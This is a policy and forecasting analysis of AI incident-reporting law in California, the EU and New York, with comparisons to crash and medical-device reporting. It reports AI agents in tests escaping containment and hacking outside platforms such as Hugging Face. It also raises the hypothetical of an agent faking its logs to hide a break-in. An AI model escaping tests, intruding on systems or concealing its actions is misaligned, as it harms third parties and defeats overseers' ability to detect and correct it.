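California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and announced an investigative subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

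The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the state's case. But the state could win without showing that a critical safety incident occurred, since it can argue that the tests were dangerous and that OpenAI misled the public about them. More than four months after the hack, the investigation had produced allegations about OpenAI's conduct but no finding on whether the hack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

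### Proposals to widen SB 53

In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed the law before its models hacked Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The request does not appear to have led to an amendment so far. It came little more than a week before 31 August, the date after which California's Legislature can pass few bills in even-numbered years. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the criticism in September, a spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The two AI laws that Newsom signed that month concern auditors.

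At a minimum, Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. That change alone would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, and perhaps the wiki. It would also make a question about critical safety incidents much more likely to resolve Yes, so forecasters would need to know whether the question follows the law as amended. "Loss of control" would still be undefined, and without the injury requirement, more cases would depend on the term's meaning.

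More broadly, they propose basing reporting on the information most likely to change what governments and the public understand about AI's risks. A company might have to report unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or security failures. This standard makes sense when reports are easy to write, because an unnecessary one does little harm. It would work badly as a resolution criterion, since two readers would have to agree on what the government already knew and what would have surprised it.

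Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to be able to adjust the reporting rules over time and demand more detail than the brief summaries now required. Fuller reports could show how long a company took to notice a breach and whether it had seen earlier warnings, which would have helped anyone judging the deception conditions in July.

### The EU's reporting duty

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports.

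The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI has signed all of it. According to The Next Web, the code gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The five-day deadline applies to hacks, but Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident, does not list cybersecurity breaches among its harms. A breach meets that definition only if it leads to a listed harm, such as serious damage to property. A company that follows the code might therefore report a breach that is not legally a serious incident. Events like the occupation of the wiki are less clear still. The Next Web points out that no obvious deadline applies when a model behaves in unintended ways but causes no concrete harm.

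Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose these fines on a company that supplies incomplete information. Fines this large give providers good reason to report doubtful cases.

### Does the Act cover an unreleased model?

Küsters argues that the Hugging Face hack probably fell outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on it. OpenAI was internally testing a model it had not released. Küsters considers this a structural gap, because companies run their most demanding tests before release, and he wants the Commission to clarify how providers should report incidents at that stage.

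Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable, though they warn that future ones may not be. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat supports their view, because Arnold and Llerena describe only the other model as unreleased. If Sol was already on the market, it was not being tested "before" release, and Article 2(8) would not exempt the test. The definition of a serious incident also includes harm that an AI system "indirectly" leads to, so Sol would not need to have been the main cause. A future hack by unreleased models alone would lack this connection to the market.

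OpenAI could reply that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model, as The Next Web reports it has said. It could also argue that the version of Sol in the test was not the version it sold, since California's complaint describes the agents as running on "experimental versions" of OpenAI's models.

The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The attack took place in the real world, but OpenAI did not intend to test there, so this is a weak basis for applying the Act. Bastians and Herbosch seem more likely to be right about this hack if Sol made a real contribution to it. Küsters has the better argument about a hack carried out entirely by an unreleased model.

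Enforcement may not settle the dispute over whether the hack was a serious incident. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg in early December that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Assessing risk is a separate duty from reporting serious incidents, so the Commission could fine OpenAI for poor risk assessment without resolving that dispute.

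### What OpenAI reported in Europe

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv and to Bastians and Herbosch. The disclosure alone does not show that OpenAI accepted a legal duty to report the hack, since a company can disclose an incident out of caution or to keep on good terms with its regulator.

The legal position on the wiki incident is less clear. On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, but he would not say when. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has explained which obligation it was filed under. The incident took place in the spring, and Reuters had established that OpenAI's leaders knew of it weeks before they spoke publicly. OpenAI might have met the code's deadlines if it filed soon after finding out, but it could have missed them by a wide margin if it filed in early September.

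Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's confirmation is better evidence because it came from a named official of the body that received the report. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) also reported it. But someone who had read only Euractiv could reasonably have resolved a question about the wiki incident as No.

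A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that there was no formal report about RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly, because the hack it did report appears to be the worst of its known incidents. Another possible explanation is that the tasks were harmless, as OpenAI says, and there was little to report.

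### The Commission's requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

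The Commission used stronger language in September. On the 11th, Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 9 October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after several cyberattacks by AI systems, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026) by the news agency dpa-AFX. Anthropic was included because one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report.

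*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

That reply would strongly affect how to resolve a question on whether the EU would "investigate" OpenAI by the end of November. The Brussels Times had announced an investigation in a headline on 7 September, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also described the EU as investigating both companies. A resolver who relied on the news could have answered Yes in September, while one who required a formal proceeding under the AI Act would have answered No, an answer the Commission's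 own description supports. The question should specify which formal step counts.

### Three questions about the same events

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecasting platform opened three questions about OpenAI's agents acting without authorization, all with a deadline of 30 November.

| Question | Best answer on the public evidence |
|---|---|
| Will there be an incident that SB 53 requires OpenAI to report? | No |
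| Will OpenAI file an incident report with the EU's AI Office? | Yes |
| Will there be a serious incident, as defined in Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act? | Probably No |

The answer to the California question rests mainly on Snow's statement, which matches the more likely reading of the law. The wiki and RubyGems incidents don't change the answer, because neither is known to have injured anyone and it would be even harder to show that they demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe. If a court later found that OpenAI should have reported the hack, the platform would have to decide whether to correct its earlier answer.

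The second question is the easiest to resolve because it is about something OpenAI did. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack is enough for a Yes, and the wiki report supports it. Small changes to the wording would make the question much harder to resolve. If it asked for a report "required by Article 55", the resolver would have to settle the argument about unreleased models. If it asked how many reports OpenAI had filed, the answer would be two according to Regnier and one according to Euractiv. Nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission could say whether the company filed the wiki report by the end of August.

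For the third question, a resolver has to compare the incidents with the harms in Article 3(49). The escape from the test was plainly a malfunction or an unplanned event, but it is difficult to show that it led to one of these harms. There were no reported deaths or injuries. Hugging Face would be hard to classify as critical infrastructure, although it matters to AI developers, and nothing suggests the disruption was irreversible. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, and no public evidence shows serious damage to property.

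The best argument for Yes is based on fundamental rights. If the agents took Hugging Face users' personal data, they may have caused a breach of EU data protection rules, which exist to protect a fundamental right. A literal reading of Article 3(49) would then support Yes, but the Commission's narrower draft guidance, written for high-risk systems, might not. A resolver would need to know what data the agents took and how many people it concerned.

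Someone could also argue that the code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches shows what "serious incident" means for general-purpose models, in which case the hack qualifies without further harm and the answer is Yes. But a voluntary code can go further than the law, and a question that cites Article 3(49) should follow that article's wording. If Bastians and Herbosch are right that Article 55 required a report, a serious incident did occur and the table's last answer is wrong. No official body has ruled on this, so the platform would have to choose between legal arguments that experts still dispute.

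The second question can therefore resolve Yes and the third No without contradiction. OpenAI had to decide whether to report before the law or all the facts were settled, and it risked a large fine if it wrongly stayed silent. The Commission can receive a report without agreeing that the incident was serious, and Regnier's comments on the wiki concerned the precision expected of such reports and the Commission's continuing contact with OpenAI. The absence of a report on RubyGems does not show that the incident fell short of the definition, because OpenAI also made that decision.

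## Confidential incident reports and the summaries regulators publish

The public knows about OpenAI's 2026 incidents because companies, researchers and journalists disclosed them. Reports that companies file with a regulator may stay secret. As KQED points out, reporting an AI incident to California's emergency office does not make it public, and no law requires AI companies to announce incidents the way hacked companies in California must announce data breaches.

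Outsiders should instead get an annual summary from Cal OES, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027. The summary is official and has a due date, which helps in resolving forecasting questions, but the law lets Cal OES decide most of what goes in it.

### What Cal OES receives and what it must release

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, governs both the incident reports and the published summary. Developers and members of the public submit brief reports that need not give any figure for deaths or damage, so even Cal OES may have to guess from a few sentences how serious an incident was. Large developers also use the office's portal to submit confidential summaries, normally every three months, of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

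The section exempts these documents, along with whistleblowers' reports, from the California Public Records Act, so nobody can obtain them through a public-records request. Cal OES or the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters notes that even these recipients may get redacted versions.

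The annual summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous summary. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. Because the information is anonymized, the summary can't name the developer or, in practice, the model. The section doesn't require dates, severity or incident types, and it doesn't clearly require a total. Cal OES could arguably comply with a paragraph that mentions "a small number" of incidents and describes them in general terms.

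The office also has a reason to be vague, because only a few companies train frontier models. If the summary described a single incident in which stolen weights led to a death in May, reporters could probably work out whose weights they were. A breakdown by month and type might identify both companies if there were only two incidents, though it would identify nobody if there were 200.

According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to publish an annual summary of all critical incident and whistleblower reports. The final text requires Cal OES only to "produce" its summary and send it to the Legislature and the Governor. The public will probably still be able to read it, because the Legislature keeps an online register of agency reports with space for a link to each one.

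The final text also limits the summaries to incidents the office has reviewed. If a company files a report on 28 December 2026 and Cal OES reviews it in January, the incident belongs in the second summary. Incidents reported by the public may never appear, because the office can choose not to review them. A total in the first summary would therefore not measure how many incidents occurred in 2026, or even how many were reported that year.

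### Will the summary arrive on time?

Cal OES does not appear to have disclosed how many reports it has received under SB 53. Its August statement about the threshold concerned only the Hugging Face hack. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) describes a 27 October Assembly hearing on the law's results, but that also seems to have produced no official count. The best public hint is Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's remark in August, reported by Mission Local, that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds for reporting an incident when it passed. A natural starting guess is therefore that the total is zero or close to it.

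The office has a poor record with another mandatory report. State law requires it to complete a review, called an after-action report, within 180 days of each declared disaster. LAist's *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports* found that it had completed six out of more than 100 since 2017. In a 2019 state audit, the manager responsible for improving these reports admitted that Cal OES had never completed them on time. Cal OES cited a shortage of staff and slow cooperation from local agencies. It also counts the 180 days from the end of a disaster declaration, and the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2475* (2026) notes that some declarations last more than a decade.

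The risk of delay for the AI summary is probably lower than this record suggests, because the summary is due on a set calendar date and draws on short reports that the office already holds. In August 2026, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed nine other reports for 2025 and none yet for 2026. The list has no filing dates, so it doesn't show whether the reports were late, but one of the nine, from the cybersecurity center that hosts the SB 53 portal, covers a fiscal year that ended in June 2024. A delay of weeks or months seems quite possible, and a delay of several years much less likely.

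The best source for the date is the Legislative Data Center's register entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It gives the due date as 1 January 2027, a public holiday, and has a column for the filing date, which was still blank in August. The California Assembly's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports Received* (2026) can serve as a second source, but it identifies reports by the date written on them. A summary dated 30 December could reach the Legislature on 11 January, so a question about whether a summary was on time should specify which date counts.

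### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's rules are close to California's. According to IRMI, a publisher of reference works on insurance, the state's new AI office must report annually to the governor and legislative leaders, starting on 1 January 2028. Incident reports are exempt from disclosure, and the annual report must leave out the same kinds of sensitive information as California's. But it must include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, which gives officials more room to describe an incident.

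New York's figures should be more complete than California's in one respect, because a developer that follows a federal reporting rule instead of a state's must send copies of its federal reports to New York but need not send them to California.

It is less clear what Illinois will release. Arnold and Llerena worry that useful information from companies' internal assessments could end up "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". Before naming an Illinois summary as a source, a question writer should check that the act requires one.

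Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they obtain under the Act confidential, especially to protect trade secrets, investigations and security. Authorities may still issue warnings, and they may share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Neither Article 73, on high-risk systems, nor Article 55, on the most capable general-purpose models, requires anyone to publish a count of serious incidents, so these articles set no publication date that a forecasting question could use.

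European regulators will nevertheless know far more than Cal OES. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These companies must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. For now, a forecasting question about EU reports has to be resolved using what companies disclose and what officials choose to confirm, as a Commission spokesperson did for the wiki incident.

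### Questions the first summary can settle

| Question | Can California's first summary settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did Cal OES file the summary by 31 March 2027? | Yes, with the register's filing date |
| Does the summary report at least one critical safety incident? | Yes, if it gives a total or describes an incident |
| Did Cal OES review an incident involving OpenAI? | Only if the total is zero |
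| Did any incident it reviewed kill or seriously injure more than 50 people? | Only if the total is zero or the summary includes a breakdown by severity |
| How many critical safety incidents happened in 2026? | No |

A total of zero would resolve more of these questions than a positive total, because it rules out every company and every level of harm among the incidents reviewed. If the total were three, the public would not know which companies had the incidents, so a forecaster who had said 60% for OpenAI and 30% for Anthropic could not be scored on either. A company might announce an incident itself, but a resolver would still have to assume that it was one of the three.

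The casualty question is also a poor fit because news organizations would almost certainly report 50 deaths caused by a frontier model months before Cal OES summarized them. The summary could add official confirmation that the event met the legal definition, but only if it were detailed enough for readers to recognize the event.

### Late, empty and ambiguous summaries

If the summary is late, a question about whether it is published on time should resolve No. A question about its contents should stay open, because a missing summary is not evidence that no incidents occurred. The question writer could let the platform wait until the end of 2027 and annul the question if no summary has appeared by then.

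However, annulling the question when the summary is late biases it toward No. A summary with no incidents is quick to write, while one that describes incidents may need lawyers to check it for trade secrets and security risks. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Cal OES has incidents to report, and that the summary has a 60% chance of appearing before the cutoff if it does and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The chance that the summary appears in time is then 81%, made up of 18% with incidents and 63% without. The right forecast is 22% (18/81) if a late summary annuls the question, and 18% if it resolves the question No. Both are well below 30%, though a longer wait would bring them closer to it.

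If a summary explicitly reports zero incidents, the question "Does the summary report at least one incident?" should resolve as No. The zero would be weak evidence about whether AI systems had behaved dangerously. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. An Anthropic manager told legislators in August that the company had searched 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models entered real organizations' systems, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Most or all of these incidents could fall outside SB 53 because they injured nobody. Companies may also fail to file required reports.

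An official count of zero can also be wrong. California agencies must tell the state's technology department each year about their own "high-risk" automated decision systems. According to *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026), they reported none in 2025 and six in 2026, including some they had missed the year before. A question about the AI incident summary should specify whether a later correction changes the outcome, especially because developers can amend their reports after filing them.

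Ambiguous wording is harder to plan for, but a question writer can guess the likely forms and decide in advance how to treat them.

| Possible wording | At least one critical safety incident? |
|---|---|
| "The office reviewed no critical safety incidents" | No |
| "The office reviewed several critical safety incidents" | Yes |
| "The office reviewed fewer than five critical safety incidents" | Unsettled, since zero is fewer than five |
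| "The office received four reports" | Unsettled, since none may have met the definition |
| No mention of incidents | Unsettled |

The platform could ask Cal OES to clarify the unsettled cases and annul the question if the office doesn't answer within, say, 60 days. Resolving them all as No would be simpler, but the result would then depend on how cautiously an official worded one sentence.

Comparisons between years need even more care. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the design choices California faces as it begins to implement the law, so the format may change after the first attempt. In November 2026 the state also published recommendations to expand incident reporting. If the Legislature adopts them, a rise from two incidents to 40 could come entirely from the new rules.

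### Forecasters who have seen the reports

People without access to the reports have to estimate whether the total in Cal OES's summary will be above zero. By the time Cal OES writes the summary, the staff who review the reports will already know, as will any legislators or officials who receive copies and perhaps employees of a company that filed a report.

If a prediction market contract on "at least one incident" trades at 20 cents, an official who has read a qualifying report can buy 1,000 contracts for $200 and collect $1,000 when the summary appears. Other traders lose the $800 difference. On a platform without money, access to the confidential report improves the official's ranking instead. The official can forecast 99% and receive an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001, while an outsider who makes a sensible forecast of 20% gets 0.64.

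The case for letting insiders take part is weak here. Their forecasts make the combined forecast more accurate, which may be all the person who asked the question cares about. But everyone should be able to read the answer once the summary comes out, so an accurate forecast a few weeks earlier is of little use. Letting insiders trade would also undermine the confidentiality rule. If the price jumped from 20 to 90 cents in mid-December, the public would learn that a company had probably filed a report. Outsiders who expect to trade against insiders may also stay away, leaving few independent forecasts.

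Some insiders could affect the result too. An official who drafts the summary can choose between "one" and "fewer than five", and an employee may be able to influence whether their company reports a borderline incident before the end of the year.

A platform can ask people with access to the reports not to take part, but it can't easily enforce this when accounts are pseudonymous. The field is also small. Of the contributors to the report by Ziosi and colleagues, one now works at Cal OES, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them has misused confidential information, but experts who would make good forecasters are also likely to take jobs where they might see such information.

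Closing the question to forecasts before the reports exist is more reliable. A question about the second summary could open in December 2026 and close at the end of that month, before Cal OES has received most of the reports it will cover. A few people might know of a report still awaiting review, but their advantage would be much smaller. The drawback is that forecasters couldn't respond to events in 2027. A platform could instead keep the question open throughout 2027 and score only the forecasts made before January 2027. For the first summary, either precaution would have had to start in 2025.

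## Under-reporting in crash and medical-device systems

Even if Cal OES published every report it received, its total would leave out incidents that companies never noticed or chose not to report. The AI reporting laws are too new to show how large that gap will be. Two other US reporting systems have longer records, one for crashes involving automated driving and the other for injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices.

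Proposals and rules for reporting AI incidents resemble those for medical devices. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, recommended "adverse event reporting" for AI, the term device regulators use. The EU AI Act's reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days also match those in the EU's medical-device rules, which are described in *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*.

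### Which crashes companies must report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes involving "Level 2" driver assistance or automated driving systems. Level 2 systems steer and control speed while a human supervises. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all of the driving in at least some conditions. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

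A crash on a public road is reportable if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of the crash, and the crash had one of the results in the table.

| Most serious result | Automated driving | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, someone taken to a hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
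| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less property damage | Same, but only if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or hit something | No report |

The order covers crashes whether or not the technology caused them. If a drunk driver rams a car that is using Level 2 assistance and its airbags deploy, the car's manufacturer has to report the crash. The reporting deadline runs from "notice", which includes allegations in a lawsuit or a news story, even if the company hasn't verified them.

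NHTSA is much more open than Cal OES will be. Every month it publishes a file with a row for each report, including the company's name, the vehicle model and the month of the crash. The only information companies can ask it to withhold is the software version, the written narrative, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

### What the 2025 amendment removed

Before June 2025, companies also had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed away but nobody was hurt and no airbag deployed. Automated-driving crashes had no $1,000 threshold, and several companies often had to report the same crash. If a driver taps a stopped robotaxi and causes a scratch that costs $600 to repair, neither the robotaxi's manufacturer nor its operator has to report it now, but both might have under the old rules.

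NHTSA justified the change in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) on the grounds that "fender bender" reports were less likely to give it anything to act on. But a forecaster who compared the totals for 2024 and 2026 could mistake a drop caused by the new rules for an improvement in car safety. NHTSA raised a similar concern in May 2026, when it declined to alter the 30-second window partly because a change could make trends harder to compare.

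A March 2026 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, still lists tow-aways among the triggers for Level 2 reports, even though an amendment had removed them.

Although the file can miss serious crashes, it also contains many events that most people wouldn't count as crashes caused by automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied reports on vehicles that can drive themselves without a human ready to take over. According to a letter from IIHS (2026), its researchers excluded 25% of the unique records because the event was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no crash. They judged 78% of the remaining crashes to be milder than those people typically report to the police, which left about 17 of every 100 records.

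### Cars that report their own crashes

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford cars using Level 2 assistance hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. Ford learned of the first crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum that its staff monitored, and of the second after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford's cars sent the company some data, but not whether an airbag had deployed. Without the forum post, Ford might not have known about the first death, and so could not have reported it, until much later.

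Tesla's cars transmit much more data. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents, about 85% of the total, and it learned of 83% of them through data sent by the car. Ford reported 35 over the same period, and nine carmakers reported fewer than 10 each. Differences between the systems may explain part of this gap, but NTSB thinks it is too large for them to explain all of it. More than half of the 2023 models from nine other major carmakers had the equipment for Level 2 driving. NTSB concludes that the database probably doesn't reflect the full extent of these crashes.

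The number of crashes each company reports is a poor basis for ranking companies by safety. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that hosts the data, warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes because it hears about more of them. Companies also don't have to tell the agency how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these data alone.

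### A report that left out the worst part

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left the dragging out of its initial reports.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It later agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

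This omission wouldn't have affected a question about the number of crashes, because Cruise did report one. A question about whether an automated car had dragged a pedestrian could have resolved as No if it relied on the first reports. The risk is at least as great under SB 53, which requires only a short statement of what happened. A company could accurately describe an AI agent's break-in but omit that the agent had also faked its logs, a detail that might determine whether the event meets the definition. Outsiders could challenge Cruise's account because the crash happened on a city street, but an incident inside an AI company's systems may have no outside witnesses.

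### Late and missing medical-device reports

US manufacturers of medical devices normally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. A study published in *The BMJ* in March 2025 measured how often they met that deadline. For each of the 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022, the researchers compared the date the company said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results.

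| Time from the company's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The press release opens by claiming that companies submitted over 1.2 million reports after the deadline. That figure includes reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. A passage quoted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025) more carefully describes the reports as "not demonstrably submitted" by the deadline. A resolver could calculate the share of late reports as 14% of all reports, 16% of those with valid dates, or 29% of all reports if every unusable date counts as late.

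About two-thirds of the reports known to be late arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. A forecasting question that closed three months after the end of a year would miss many of these. Manufacturers filed 1,004 of the 13,587 death reports late. Manufacturers also supplied the dates, so the true delays could be longer.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its reports were based on observations from a March 2020 inspection. If an inspection leads a company to file a backlog, the number of reports for that year jumps even though the injuries happened earlier.

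The BMJ study covers only reports that reached the FDA, so it can't show how many never did. Surveys of health workers give an indirect hint. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* found that about 45% of respondents across 16 studies had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% across 17 studies had ever reported one. These figures don't give a rate of missing FDA reports, because they come from different groups of people, the results varied widely between studies, and manufacturers have stronger reporting duties than most doctors and nurses. Still, manufacturers can't report injuries unless hospitals or patients tell them about them.

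Searches can also miss events because of how reports are classified. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports for stand-alone medical software among 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019. It searched by product code, so it wouldn't have found a software fault inside an infusion pump. A count of medical AI injuries that used the same method would miss those caused by AI built into other devices.

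### Why companies report or stay silent

A report can alert a regulator, give evidence to people who sue, and embarrass the company if it becomes public. Preparing it also takes time, though usually not much. NHTSA estimates about two hours per crash report, split among an engineer, two managers and a lawyer, but investigating an AI agent's behavior could take weeks.

Fines discourage under-reporting. Under the crash-reporting order, they can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A company may also report to appear cooperative. A rule that reporting is not an admission of fault, like the one on the EU's draft form, makes that easier.

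The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. To illustrate these incentives with invented numbers, suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that the state would discover an unreported incident and impose the full penalty. The expected fine is $100,000. If filing a report raises the chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by one percentage point, the expected cost of reporting is $500,000. A company that considered only these two amounts would not report the incident. Most companies would also consider what happens if the public discovers that they hid something. Cruise's fines totaled $2 million, but losing permission to operate in California probably hurt it more.

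Confidentiality may improve reporting by making it less embarrassing. NHTSA's public file makes Tesla look worse than manufacturers that know less about their own cars. Cal OES's anonymized summary won't make an AI company look worse for monitoring its models carefully, but it also won't let outsiders check whether other companies are under-reporting.

Companies also have a reason not to look for incidents. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that the "notice" rule lets manufacturers avoid reporting by not collecting crash data. It proposes extending the duty to any manufacturer that is technically able to monitor its vehicles. SB 53 has a similar weakness because its 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic found three intrusions by searching 141,000 test logs, and a company that never searched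 its logs might have found none.

### The reporting chain as a formula

An incident has to pass through several steps before it appears in a published total. If *N* is the true number of incidents, the expected published count is

E(count) = *N* × *d* × *j* × *f* × *t*,

where *d* is the share that companies detect, *j* is the share of detected incidents that they judge reportable, *f* is the share of those that they file, and *t* is the share of filed reports that the regulator publishes by the question's deadline.

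Suppose that 100 incidents meet a law's definition in one year. The table shows how many remain at each step of the chain in two cases, using invented shares. In the second case, companies detect twice as many incidents, and the other shares stay the same.

| Step | Share | Incidents left | Incidents left with better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occur | | 100 | 100 |
| Company detects the incident | 30%, then 60% | 30 | 60 |
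| Company judges it reportable | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| Company files a report | 80% | 12 | 24 |
| Regulator publishes it in time | 75% | 9 | 18 |

The published count doubles from 9 to 18, but the harm is the same. A newspaper could accurately report that the official count of AI incidents had doubled, and most readers would conclude that AI had become more dangerous.

Something similar could soon happen with cars. In April 2026, NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. If NHTSA agrees, reports should rise as these cars replace older ones, even if people drive as safely as before.

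The chain matters even more when incidents are rare. If AI companies have an average of two independent qualifying incidents a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 86%. With the first set of shares, only 9% of incidents reach the published total, so the chance that it includes at least one is about 16%. Doubling detection raises that to about 30%. Any of these three probabilities could be a good answer to a question titled "Will there be a serious AI incident next year?", depending on what its criteria measure.

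The formula doesn't account for false alarms and duplicates, which add to the count. If 25% of published records don't belong there, as IIHS found in its sample, a total of 12 contains only nine real incidents.

### Can a biased count still show a trend?

Forecasters can arguably ignore under-reporting if its rate stays the same. If 9% of incidents reach the published total every year, a rise in that total from 9 to 18 means that real incidents have doubled. Forecasters don't need to know the percentage, because it cancels out when they divide one year's total by the other's.

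This argument works best when the same companies report under the same rules with the same equipment. Crashes involving automated driving systems meet these conditions better than Level 2 crashes do, because the vehicles usually have many sensors and, as NHTSA notes, companies can generally report their crashes quickly and in detail. But even for these crashes, the 2025 amendment makes totals from before and after it hard to compare.

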